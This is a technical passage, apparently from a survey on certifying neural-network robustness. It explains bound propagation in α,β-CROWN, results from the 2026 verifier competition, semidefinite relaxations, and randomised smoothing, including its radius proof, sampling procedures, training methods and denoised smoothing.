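The program α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with a fast single-neuron relaxation. The α and β in its name stand for two sets of numbers that it adjusts to raise the bound.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines under the unstable ReLUs. CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. In the half of the toy problem where h₂ ≥ 0, keeping the first neuron's slope at ¾ leaves the bound at −0.15. Raising the slope to 1 increases the bound to 0.1, which completes the proof for that half.

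The β values are multipliers for the constraints that splitting introduces. In the half where h₂ ≤ 0, a lower slope of 1 gives the bound h₁ + 2.1. Its minimum over the original box of inputs is 1.1, at (0, −1). But h₂ is 1 at that input, so the input isn't in this half at all. Because h₂ is never positive here, adding βh₂ to the bound can only lower it, and the result is still valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 the bound becomes

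h₁ + h₂ + 2.1 = 2x₁ + 2.1

which is at least 2.1 for every x₁ from 0 to 2. The multiplier has raised the guaranteed minimum from 1.1 to 2.1, and the verifier never had to call a linear-programming solver. Graphics processors can run these calculations for many subproblems at once.

The verifier also uses cutting planes, such as r₂ − r₁ ≤ 2, which are extra inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. Its BICCOS component infers new cuts from subproblems the search has already ruled out, so work on one branch can shorten the search on others.

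*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more recent component, clipping. Verifiers usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once, before the search begins, because recomputing them for every subproblem would take too long. The ranges then stay looser than they need to be. Clipping uses each subproblem's constraints to shrink the input region, which tightens the ranges.

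In the half of the toy problem where h₂ ≤ 0, every input has x₁ ≤ x₂. Since x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ is at most 1, both must lie between 0 and 1. This shrinks the input box from 2 × 2 to 1 × 1. On the smaller box, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron is always on and needs no triangle.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their second method, complete clipping, uses the exact region instead of the box around it. Here that region is the triangle within the small square where x₁ ≤ x₂. If the network had a third neuron with input 2x₁ − x₂, that input could reach 2 on the square but only 1 on the triangle.

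For one network with three hidden layers, recomputing all the ranges took 10 seconds per subproblem, while updating them from a clipped box took 0.3 seconds. Clipping also reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96% on some benchmarks.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries, each requiring either a proof or a counterexample. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier for ImageNet. The time limit per query was 20 seconds for a small text classifier, 100 seconds for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 20 minutes on average for VGG-16.

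α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 3,164 queries, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

The organisers also had a simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither produces a proof. It solved 1,551 queries, or 46%, but only 544 of these were proofs. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching somewhat, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed queries that CROWN could prove on its own. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, SuperSimple proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 queries and found counterexamples for another 33.

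The 93.8% success rate therefore depends on how people chose the queries, and doesn't mean that a verifier can settle 93.8% of images for any given network. VGG-16 is a large network, but in some of its queries the attacker may change only a single pixel.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six networks that better test progress on robust classifiers. They were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes attack loss and interval loss. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, and the wide networks have more neurons in each layer. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

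| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
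| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The standard network's 66.04% at 2/255 is slightly higher than AD-CERT's 65.08%. The wide network might be more robust still. Its true robust accuracy would be 74.61% if every image on which the verifier timed out is robust, while the standard network's is at most 72.62%. Slow verification now limits what researchers can prove at 2/255. At 8/255, as with AD-CERT's network, better verification could add very little.

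The competition included 60 queries from these six networks, and 18 of those queries had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other program.

### Semidefinite relaxations and the ℓ2 norm

Semidefinite relaxations pass the single-neuron barrier by keeping track of products of neuron values. A ReLU with input ẑ and output z satisfies three conditions exactly:

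z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z(z − ẑ) = 0

The last condition is nonlinear because it multiplies unknowns together. The relaxation introduces a new unknown for every product, such as P for z² and Q for zẑ, and the condition becomes P = Q. To keep the new unknowns connected to the values they stand for, the relaxation arranges them in a matrix M and requires M to be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Among other things, this forces P to be at least z². The bound is valid because every matrix of true products meets this requirement, but it may be loose because some other matrices do too.

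Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used a semidefinite relaxation, published in 2018, to obtain a 35% error bound on MNIST. Wong and Kolter's bound was lower, at 5.82%. Semidefinite relaxations can give tighter bounds than linear ones, but the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons.

*(DNN)²*, by Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), studies a stricter semidefinite relaxation that also requires every product to be non-negative. This requirement is valid because z and z − ẑ are both non-negative. It gives a strictly smaller region than the ordinary relaxation for two neurons that receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, like those in the toy network. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of queries.

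But these networks are tiny. Solving the relaxation directly ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons each. The researchers' faster method replaces the large matrix with the product of a thin matrix and its transpose, but this makes the problem non-convex. A local minimum can serve as a bound only after a further calculation verifies that it is global, and that calculation is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original.

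Semidefinite ideas have worked better in practice inside bound propagation, particularly for ℓ2 attacks. Methods such as α-CROWN give each neuron a separate range, and together these ranges form a box. If the attacker can only move the inputs to 100 neurons within a ball, the corners of the box around it are √100 = 10 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The lines that replace the ReLUs must be valid at those corners even though the attacker can't reach them.

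SDP-CROWN (2025) adds to the box an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the box's sides. This works well on networks trained so that small changes in the input change the output only slightly. In other networks, a layer's weights can rotate and flatten the ellipsoid so much that a new ellipsoid that contains it and has axes parallel to the box's sides is far too big. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the rotated and flattened shape. They also replace the semidefinite condition with a simpler one that implies it and can be checked quickly on a GPU.

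The table gives certified accuracy for three networks that were not specially trained to limit their response to input changes. The last column gives accuracy under the PGD attack, which no certified accuracy can exceed.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN, with branching | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method, with branching | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
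| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

On all three networks, the new relaxation without branching certified more images than β-CROWN did with up to 150 seconds of branching per image. On the MNIST network, adding branching brought it within two percentage points of the attack's upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the gap is about 14 points, even though the radii are small. The larger radius, 32/255 (about 0.125), is a quarter of the radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet result with smoothing.

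## How does adding random noise yield a certificate?

Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote of a network over noisy copies of an input. The proof uses only the share of votes that each class receives, so it doesn't require the network's weights or the layer-by-layer bounds of convex relaxations.

The original model is the base classifier f, and the majority vote is the smoothed classifier g:

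g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

The noise η has one entry for each input value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses σ once and uses it for every input.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. At this noise level, smoothing can certify only perturbations with an ℓ2 length below 2.

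Changing the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. When σ = 0.5 and δ has length 0.1, they share 92% of their probability, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than eight percentage points, for any classifier f. A class that wins by a wide enough margin at x therefore also wins at x + δ.

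### The first guarantees

The first proof of this kind came from privacy research. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record in a database hardly changes the probability of any output. Adding random noise is the standard way to do this. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

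Let p be the probability of some class at x, and p′ its probability at x + δ. Differential privacy guarantees that

p ≤ e^β p′ + γ

and that the same holds with p and p′ swapped. The smaller β and γ are, the less the probabilities can change. Gaussian noise gives this guarantee for every perturbation of length up to L if σ is at least (L/β)√(2 ln(1.25/γ)), for any β up to 1.

Suppose the most likely class has probability pA at x and the runner-up has pB. At x + δ, the first class then has a probability of at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and no rival has more than e^β pB + γ. The first class stays ahead if

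pA > e^(2β) pB + (1 + e^β)γ

The certified radius is the largest L for which some β and γ meet this condition.

Anything computed from a differentially private output is also differentially private. The guarantee therefore holds whatever layers come after the noise, which let Lecuyer and colleagues apply their method, PixelDP, to Google's Inception network. PixelDP was the first certified defence that worked at the scale of ImageNet.

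In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The divergence of order a between the two clouds of noisy copies is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and running both clouds through f cannot increase it. They also calculated the smallest divergence that could change the most likely class, so the prediction cannot change if the divergence between the clouds is smaller than this.

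Both guarantees are valid, but they certify smaller radii than necessary. With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the privacy argument gives a radius of about 0.20 and the Rényi argument about 0.52. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the best possible radius under the same conditions, which is 0.64 for these values.

### The radius formula

Their theorem guarantees that g returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

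R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A standard normal variable is less than 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0.

With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

| Share of votes for the top class, pA | Radius with two classes |
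|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ |
| 0.75 | 0.67σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ |

The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1, but only slowly. For a fixed pA, it is also proportional to σ. However, more noise usually makes the base classifier less accurate, which lowers pA, so increasing σ doesn't necessarily increase the radius.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and the base classifier f labels a share pA of the noisy copies of x "cat". Many other classifiers would have the same share at x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the proof finds the one that labels the fewest noisy copies of x + δ "cat". If that classifier still labels more than half of them "cat", then so do all the others, including f.

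Any point z could be a noisy copy of x or of x + δ, but the two probability densities at z differ. Dividing the second by the first gives

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The perturbation makes points far ahead in that direction more likely and points behind x less likely.

The worst classifier therefore assigns "cat" to the points with the lowest ratios until they add up to a share pA, and "dog" to everything else. Its "cat" region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

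No other "cat" region with the same share at x has a smaller share at x + δ than the half-space. Any such region leaves out some points behind the boundary and includes points beyond it that are, in total, equally likely at x. The points beyond the boundary have higher ratios, so they are more likely at x + δ, and the swap can only raise the share of "cat" there. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

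The rest is a calculation along a single line. In the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so a half-space with share pA has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. From x + δ, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂ away. The share of "cat" has become

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

For pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 away from x. A perturbation of length 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 lowers the guaranteed share to 50%.

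With more than two classes, the worst classifier has a second half-space on the far side, where it returns the runner-up. As the top class's share falls, the runner-up's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same result. If p(x) is the probability of any one class, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when the input moves by δ. The gap between the top class and the runner-up on this scale therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖₂/σ. Setting this bound equal to the original gap and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

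### Tightness and generality

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula using only pA and pB can certify a larger radius. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has these probabilities at x, but its smoothed version changes its answer under the perturbation. The half-space classifier from the proof is an example. The perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify therefore form an ℓ2 ball, which is why the method suits the ℓ2 norm.

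Smoothing does not change the predictions of a linear two-class classifier, and the bound is exact because the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, this distance is 2. With σ = 1, the correct side receives Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% of the votes, and the radius is 1 × 2 = 2. With σ = 2, it receives only 84.1%, but the radius is still 2 × 1 = 2.

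For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger than R. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns "dog" between −0.53 and 0.53 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0, about 60% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g returns "cat" with a certified radius of about 0.24. Moving x in either direction only makes "cat" more likely, so no perturbation of any size can change the answer. The certified radius is still only 0.24 because the formula uses only the vote share.

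The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier f. The proof covers every function with the given probabilities, so the theorem holds for any architecture, activation function or size, and even if f behaves randomly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property.

### Estimating the votes

If f is a neural network, nobody can calculate pA exactly, because this would require adding up the probability of every noisy image that f labels "cat". Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with two procedures called PREDICT and CERTIFY. Both let the user set a failure probability α, usually 0.001.

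PREDICT returns only a label. It runs f on n noisy copies and counts the votes for the two most common classes. Then it computes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the winner, and otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. With 100 copies, only two classes receiving votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the winner if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

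On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies. It was correct on 65% of the test images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it took 15 seconds, was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. So most of the images on which it abstained with 100 copies were ones the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway. However, an attacker may be able to force abstentions by pushing an image towards an even split.

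CERTIFY returns a label and a radius:

1. It runs f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and takes the most common class as its guess for the top class.
2. It runs f on a large number of new copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for that class.
3. From this count it calculates a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains.

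The second step needs new copies because a class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its probability. The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a sample. The bound is the smallest value of pA that would produce a count at least this high with probability α.

Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat". The lower bound on pA is then about 0.897, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 it would be if pA were known to be 0.9. If CERTIFY had used only 100 copies and 90 had received that label, the bound would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

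CERTIFY uses 1 − pA as an upper limit for the runner-up's probability instead of estimating it. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, so this loses little. But it means CERTIFY can't certify a prediction when the top class has less than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can still give a useful radius in that case, particularly when heavy noise spreads the votes over many classes. For example, it gives 0.51σ when pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1.

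### The sampling cap

The number of samples limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), because a class with exactly this probability would win every vote with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and the largest possible radius is

σΦ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81σ

A classifier that returns "cat" for every input is robust to perturbations of any size, but CERTIFY would report a radius of only 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, this is about 0.95, so no image can be certified at radius 1.0.

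The cap rises very slowly with the number of noisy copies. It is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.83σ for ten million. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

### The 2019 results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, as the base classifier for ImageNet. They trained one network for each noise level, which took about three days on four graphics cards, and certified 500 test images.

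| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The table shows that adding more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labels two thirds of the unaltered images correctly, but its largest certified radius is just under 1.0. At σ = 1.00, some certificates reach radius 3.0, but the classifier mislabels more than half of the unaltered images.

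Certifying one image took 110 seconds. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the full ImageNet test set would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

The percentages are approximate for two reasons. Each certificate has a failure probability of up to 0.1%, so 500 images should yield at most 0.5 false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for this statistically made almost no difference. The small number of images matters more, because it leaves the 49% figure with a standard error of about two percentage points.

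### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it certifies nothing if the classifier can't recognise noisy images. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs. At moderate noise levels, the sets of clean and noisy photographs hardly overlap, and ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier to label the noisy ones correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) therefore describes the method's generality as largely theoretical, since useful certificates usually require a network trained for noise. The alternative is to clean each noisy copy with a denoiser before the classifier labels it.

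Cohen and colleagues, like Lecuyer and colleagues before them, added Gaussian noise to every training image and trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Lowering this loss on noisy images approximately raises a lower bound on the log-probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly. The training noise level should match the σ used for certification, because certified accuracy fell when the two differed. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

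Training on noise teaches the network to classify each noisy copy correctly, but it doesn't directly reward a large certified radius. Later training methods try to reward one directly. They still use CERTIFY to produce the certificates, so a flaw in the training can lower the radii but can't make the certificates invalid.

### SmoothAdv

Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches for a perturbation that makes the vote wrong, adds noise to copies of the perturbed image, and trains the base classifier to label them correctly.

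A vote count is a poor target for a gradient attack, because a tiny change in the image usually changes no votes. SmoothAdv therefore uses the class probabilities that f computes before it picks a label. Let F(x) be the probability that f assigns to the correct class. The attack looks for the permitted x′ with the highest value of

−log(average of F(x′ + η) over the noise)

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that averaged the logarithms of the noisy copies' probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their average, and it was not effective. Suppose two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. SmoothAdv's loss is 0.69, the same as if both copies gave 0.5, because the average probability is 0.5 in both cases. The earlier attack averages the separate losses, which gives 1.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. It could therefore increase its loss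 by making a few copies extremely wrong, without changing the average prediction.

In training, the attack estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies. Every step of the attack uses the same copies, and the network then trains on them. Adversarial training of the base classifier alone did not work nearly as well, since it prepares the network for perturbed images without noise.

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with pre-training and extra unlabelled images. Each figure is for the best classifier at that radius among many training runs.

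### MACER and consistency regularisation

Attacking every training image several times is slow. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) needs no attacks because it trains directly on the formula for the certified radius. Its loss has one term that penalises wrong predictions and another that penalises correct predictions whose radius is below a target.

This required two changes to the formula. Zhai and colleagues replaced vote counts, which have no useful gradient, with average class probabilities, and proved that the same radius formula holds for a classifier smoothed in this way. They also made the second term drop to zero once an image reaches the target radius. The slope of Φ⁻¹ becomes very large near 0 and 1, which would make training unstable, and this cutoff keeps the steepest parts of the curve from affecting the weights.

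Jeong and Shin (2020) proposed a simpler method in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. It keeps ordinary noise training and adds a penalty when the predictions for different noisy copies of an image disagree with their average. The penalty encourages f to give the same label to every noisy copy, in which case pA is 1 and the radius is as large as the sampling allows. Two copies per image are enough, and the only new setting is the weight of the penalty.

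Jeong and Shin compared the methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using the same 110-layer network and σ = 0.25. The training times are for similar networks at σ = 0.5 on one graphics card.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 76.6% | 61.2% | 42.2% | 25.1% | 4.6 hours |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 23.1 hours |
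| MACER | 79.5% | 69.0% | 55.8% | 40.6% | 14.1 hours |
| Noise with consistency penalty | 75.9% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 8.7 hours |

At radius 0.5, all three methods greatly improve on noise training and differ little from one another. MACER is best at small radii and SmoothAdv at large ones. The consistency penalty comes close to SmoothAdv at radius 0.75 and takes well under half the training time. MACER's original paper reported 59% at radius 0.5 instead of 55.8%, and Jeong and Shin attribute the difference to its use of only 500 test images.

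### Easy and hard images

Researchers often rank these methods by average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, with wrong predictions counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this measure gives too much weight to easy images. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more to the radius than raising it from 0.5 to 0.75. A training method can therefore improve its average by raising pA on images that are already easy.

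In an extreme case, half of the test images are cats, half are dogs, and a classifier always returns "cat". With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, it gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ on every cat and zero on every dog, an average of 1.9σ. A far more useful classifier, which correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image, averages only about 1.26σ.

Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in real training methods, including SmoothAdv and the consistency penalty. Compared with plain noise training, these methods raised pA on easy images and lowered it on hard ones. Jeong and Shin's results show this trade-off at σ = 0.5, where a strong consistency penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.0% to 37.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 65.7% to 59.0%.

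To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues modified plain noise training by discarding the hard images partway through, giving more weight to the easy ones and searching for the noise most harmful to those easy images. The resulting network had the highest average certified radius reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. They recommend publishing the distribution of pA over the test set instead of the average radius, since the distribution shows how a classifier does on both hard and easy images.

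## How can a pretrained classifier be certified without retraining it?

Smoothing an ordinary classifier produces very few certified predictions. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ResNet-50 and could certify only 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. At the noise level they used, the smoothed classifier labelled just 12% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed 110-layer network did no better than guessing. The smoothing theorem applies to these networks, but they were trained on images without noise, so they label few noisy copies correctly.

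Retraining on noisy images solves this, but not everyone can or wants to retrain. A customer of a commercial image-labelling service has no access to the model, and a company that has tested and deployed one model may not want to maintain a second. Salman and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it.

### The denoiser as part of the base classifier

A denoiser D is a network that takes a noisy image and returns a cleaned one. Denoised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input, cleans each copy, passes it to the pretrained classifier f, and takes the majority vote:

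g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(D(x + η)) = c)

The theorem applies unchanged because it holds for any base classifier that maps an image to a label, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the share of votes for the right class, which shrinks the certified radius, but it can't make a certificate false.

The defender must add noise before denoising the image. If the noise came afterwards, the certificate would cover only small changes to the denoised image. A denoiser can turn a small change in its input into a much larger change in its output, so the certificate would prove little about the original image.

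A one-number input shows how much a denoiser can help. Suppose every clean cat has the value 1 and every clean dog has the value −1. A classifier trained only on clean data returns "cat" between 0.5 and 1.5, "dog" between −1.5 and −0.5, and "bird" everywhere else, where its training data did not determine the label. With σ = 0.5, only 68% of the noisy copies of a cat land in the "cat" range, which gives a certified radius of 0.24. A denoiser that moves every value to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, sends 97.7% of the copies to 1. This raises the radius to 1.0, the distance from the cat to the midpoint between the classes.

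The denoiser only has to remove the noise that the defender added, and doesn't have to find the attacker's perturbation. Suppose an attacker moves the cat from 1 to 0.6, and the noise then shifts it by −0.3, to 0.3. An unaltered cat with noise of −0.7 would also land on 0.3, so the denoiser can't tell the two cases apart. It doesn't need to, because the theorem already guarantees that a short perturbation can't change the vote shares much.

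Removing the defender's own noise is much easier than removing an attacker's perturbation, because Gaussian noise has a known distribution and the defender can generate unlimited training examples of it. An attacker chooses the perturbation after studying the defence.

### Earlier denoising defences

Researchers had tried for years to remove the attacker's perturbation. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made the most successful attempt in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. On ImageNet images that an attacker had changed by up to four levels per pixel, it removed about a fifth of the perturbation but raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The remaining perturbation, though small, grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the label.

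Liao and colleagues then trained the denoiser so that the classifier's internal values or scores on the cleaned image would match those on the original. This version won a competition for defences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But in their own "white-box" tests, they generated the attacks without taking the denoiser into account.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran an ordinary PGD attack on the denoiser and classifier as a single network. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and could produce any chosen target label. They also reduced accuracy to 0% under Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image.

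Denoised smoothing has almost the same parts as these defences, but it comes with a proof that no attack within the certified radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, even if the attacker knows every weight of the denoiser. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used a denoiser in a certified defence, to scale PixelDP to a large network. However, they trained it only to reconstruct images and then trained the classifier further, a step Salman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

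### Two ways to train the denoiser

The usual objective for a denoiser is the mean squared error between the cleaned image and the original:

L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + η) − x‖₂²

This requires only a collection of clean images, without labels and without the classifier.

The other objective is stability. It penalises the denoiser if the classifier's prediction for the cleaned image differs from its prediction for the original:

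L_Stab = average of the cross-entropy between F(D(x + η)) and f(x)

Here F gives the classifier's probabilities and f(x) is its label for the clean image. If F gives that label a probability of 0.9 after denoising, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the denoiser, but only the denoiser's weights change. True labels aren't needed, and Salman and colleagues got about the same results when they used them in place of the classifier's own labels.

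The example of cats and dogs on the number line shows why the two objectives lead to different denoisers. If cats and dogs are equally common and a noisy copy has the value 0.1, the original was a cat with probability 0.69 and a dog with probability 0.31. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of 1 and −1 weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.38. This is outside the range for "cat", so the classifier returns "bird". With the best denoiser by squared error, the cat gets 95.8% of the votes and a radius of 0.86. The denoiser that always moves values to 1 or −1 gives a radius of 1.0, even though its expected squared error at 0.1 is higher, at 1.24 compared with 0.86.

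With photographs, too, an average of several plausible originals is a blurred image, and the classifier was trained on few of those. Stability-trained denoisers produce worse-looking images but give better certification results. In one picture of an elephant at σ = 1.0, the stability-trained denoiser left strange artefacts that the other denoiser did not.

Stability training takes longer because every step also runs the classifier. For CIFAR-10, one denoiser took about 10 hours to train on a single graphics card, compared with 47 minutes for squared error, and each noise level needs its own denoiser. To save time, Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers on squared error first and then briefly on stability. This was the only form of stability training they used for ImageNet, because training on stability throughout would have taken too long.

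### Full access and surrogate classifiers

Stability training needs the classifier's gradients, which only someone with its weights can compute. A user who can only send queries has to train the denoiser using surrogates, which are other classifiers for the same task whose weights are available. The user then puts the denoiser in front of the target classifier, hoping that the target will also correctly classify the denoised images that the surrogates classify correctly.

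For pure stability training on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used 14 surrogates with different architectures, because a denoiser trained with only one didn't transfer well. With the combined objective, one surrogate was enough. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they used either an 18-layer or a 34-layer ResNet as the surrogate, with roughly the same results.

These conditions were favourable because the surrogates had the same classes and training data as the target and, on ImageNet, came from the same family of networks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) object in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that choosing a surrogate requires knowing the target's model type and task. A suitable surrogate might not exist for a proprietary medical system.

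### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius. The last column is for networks trained on noisy images by Cohen and colleagues' method.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, queries only | Denoiser, full access | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
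| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
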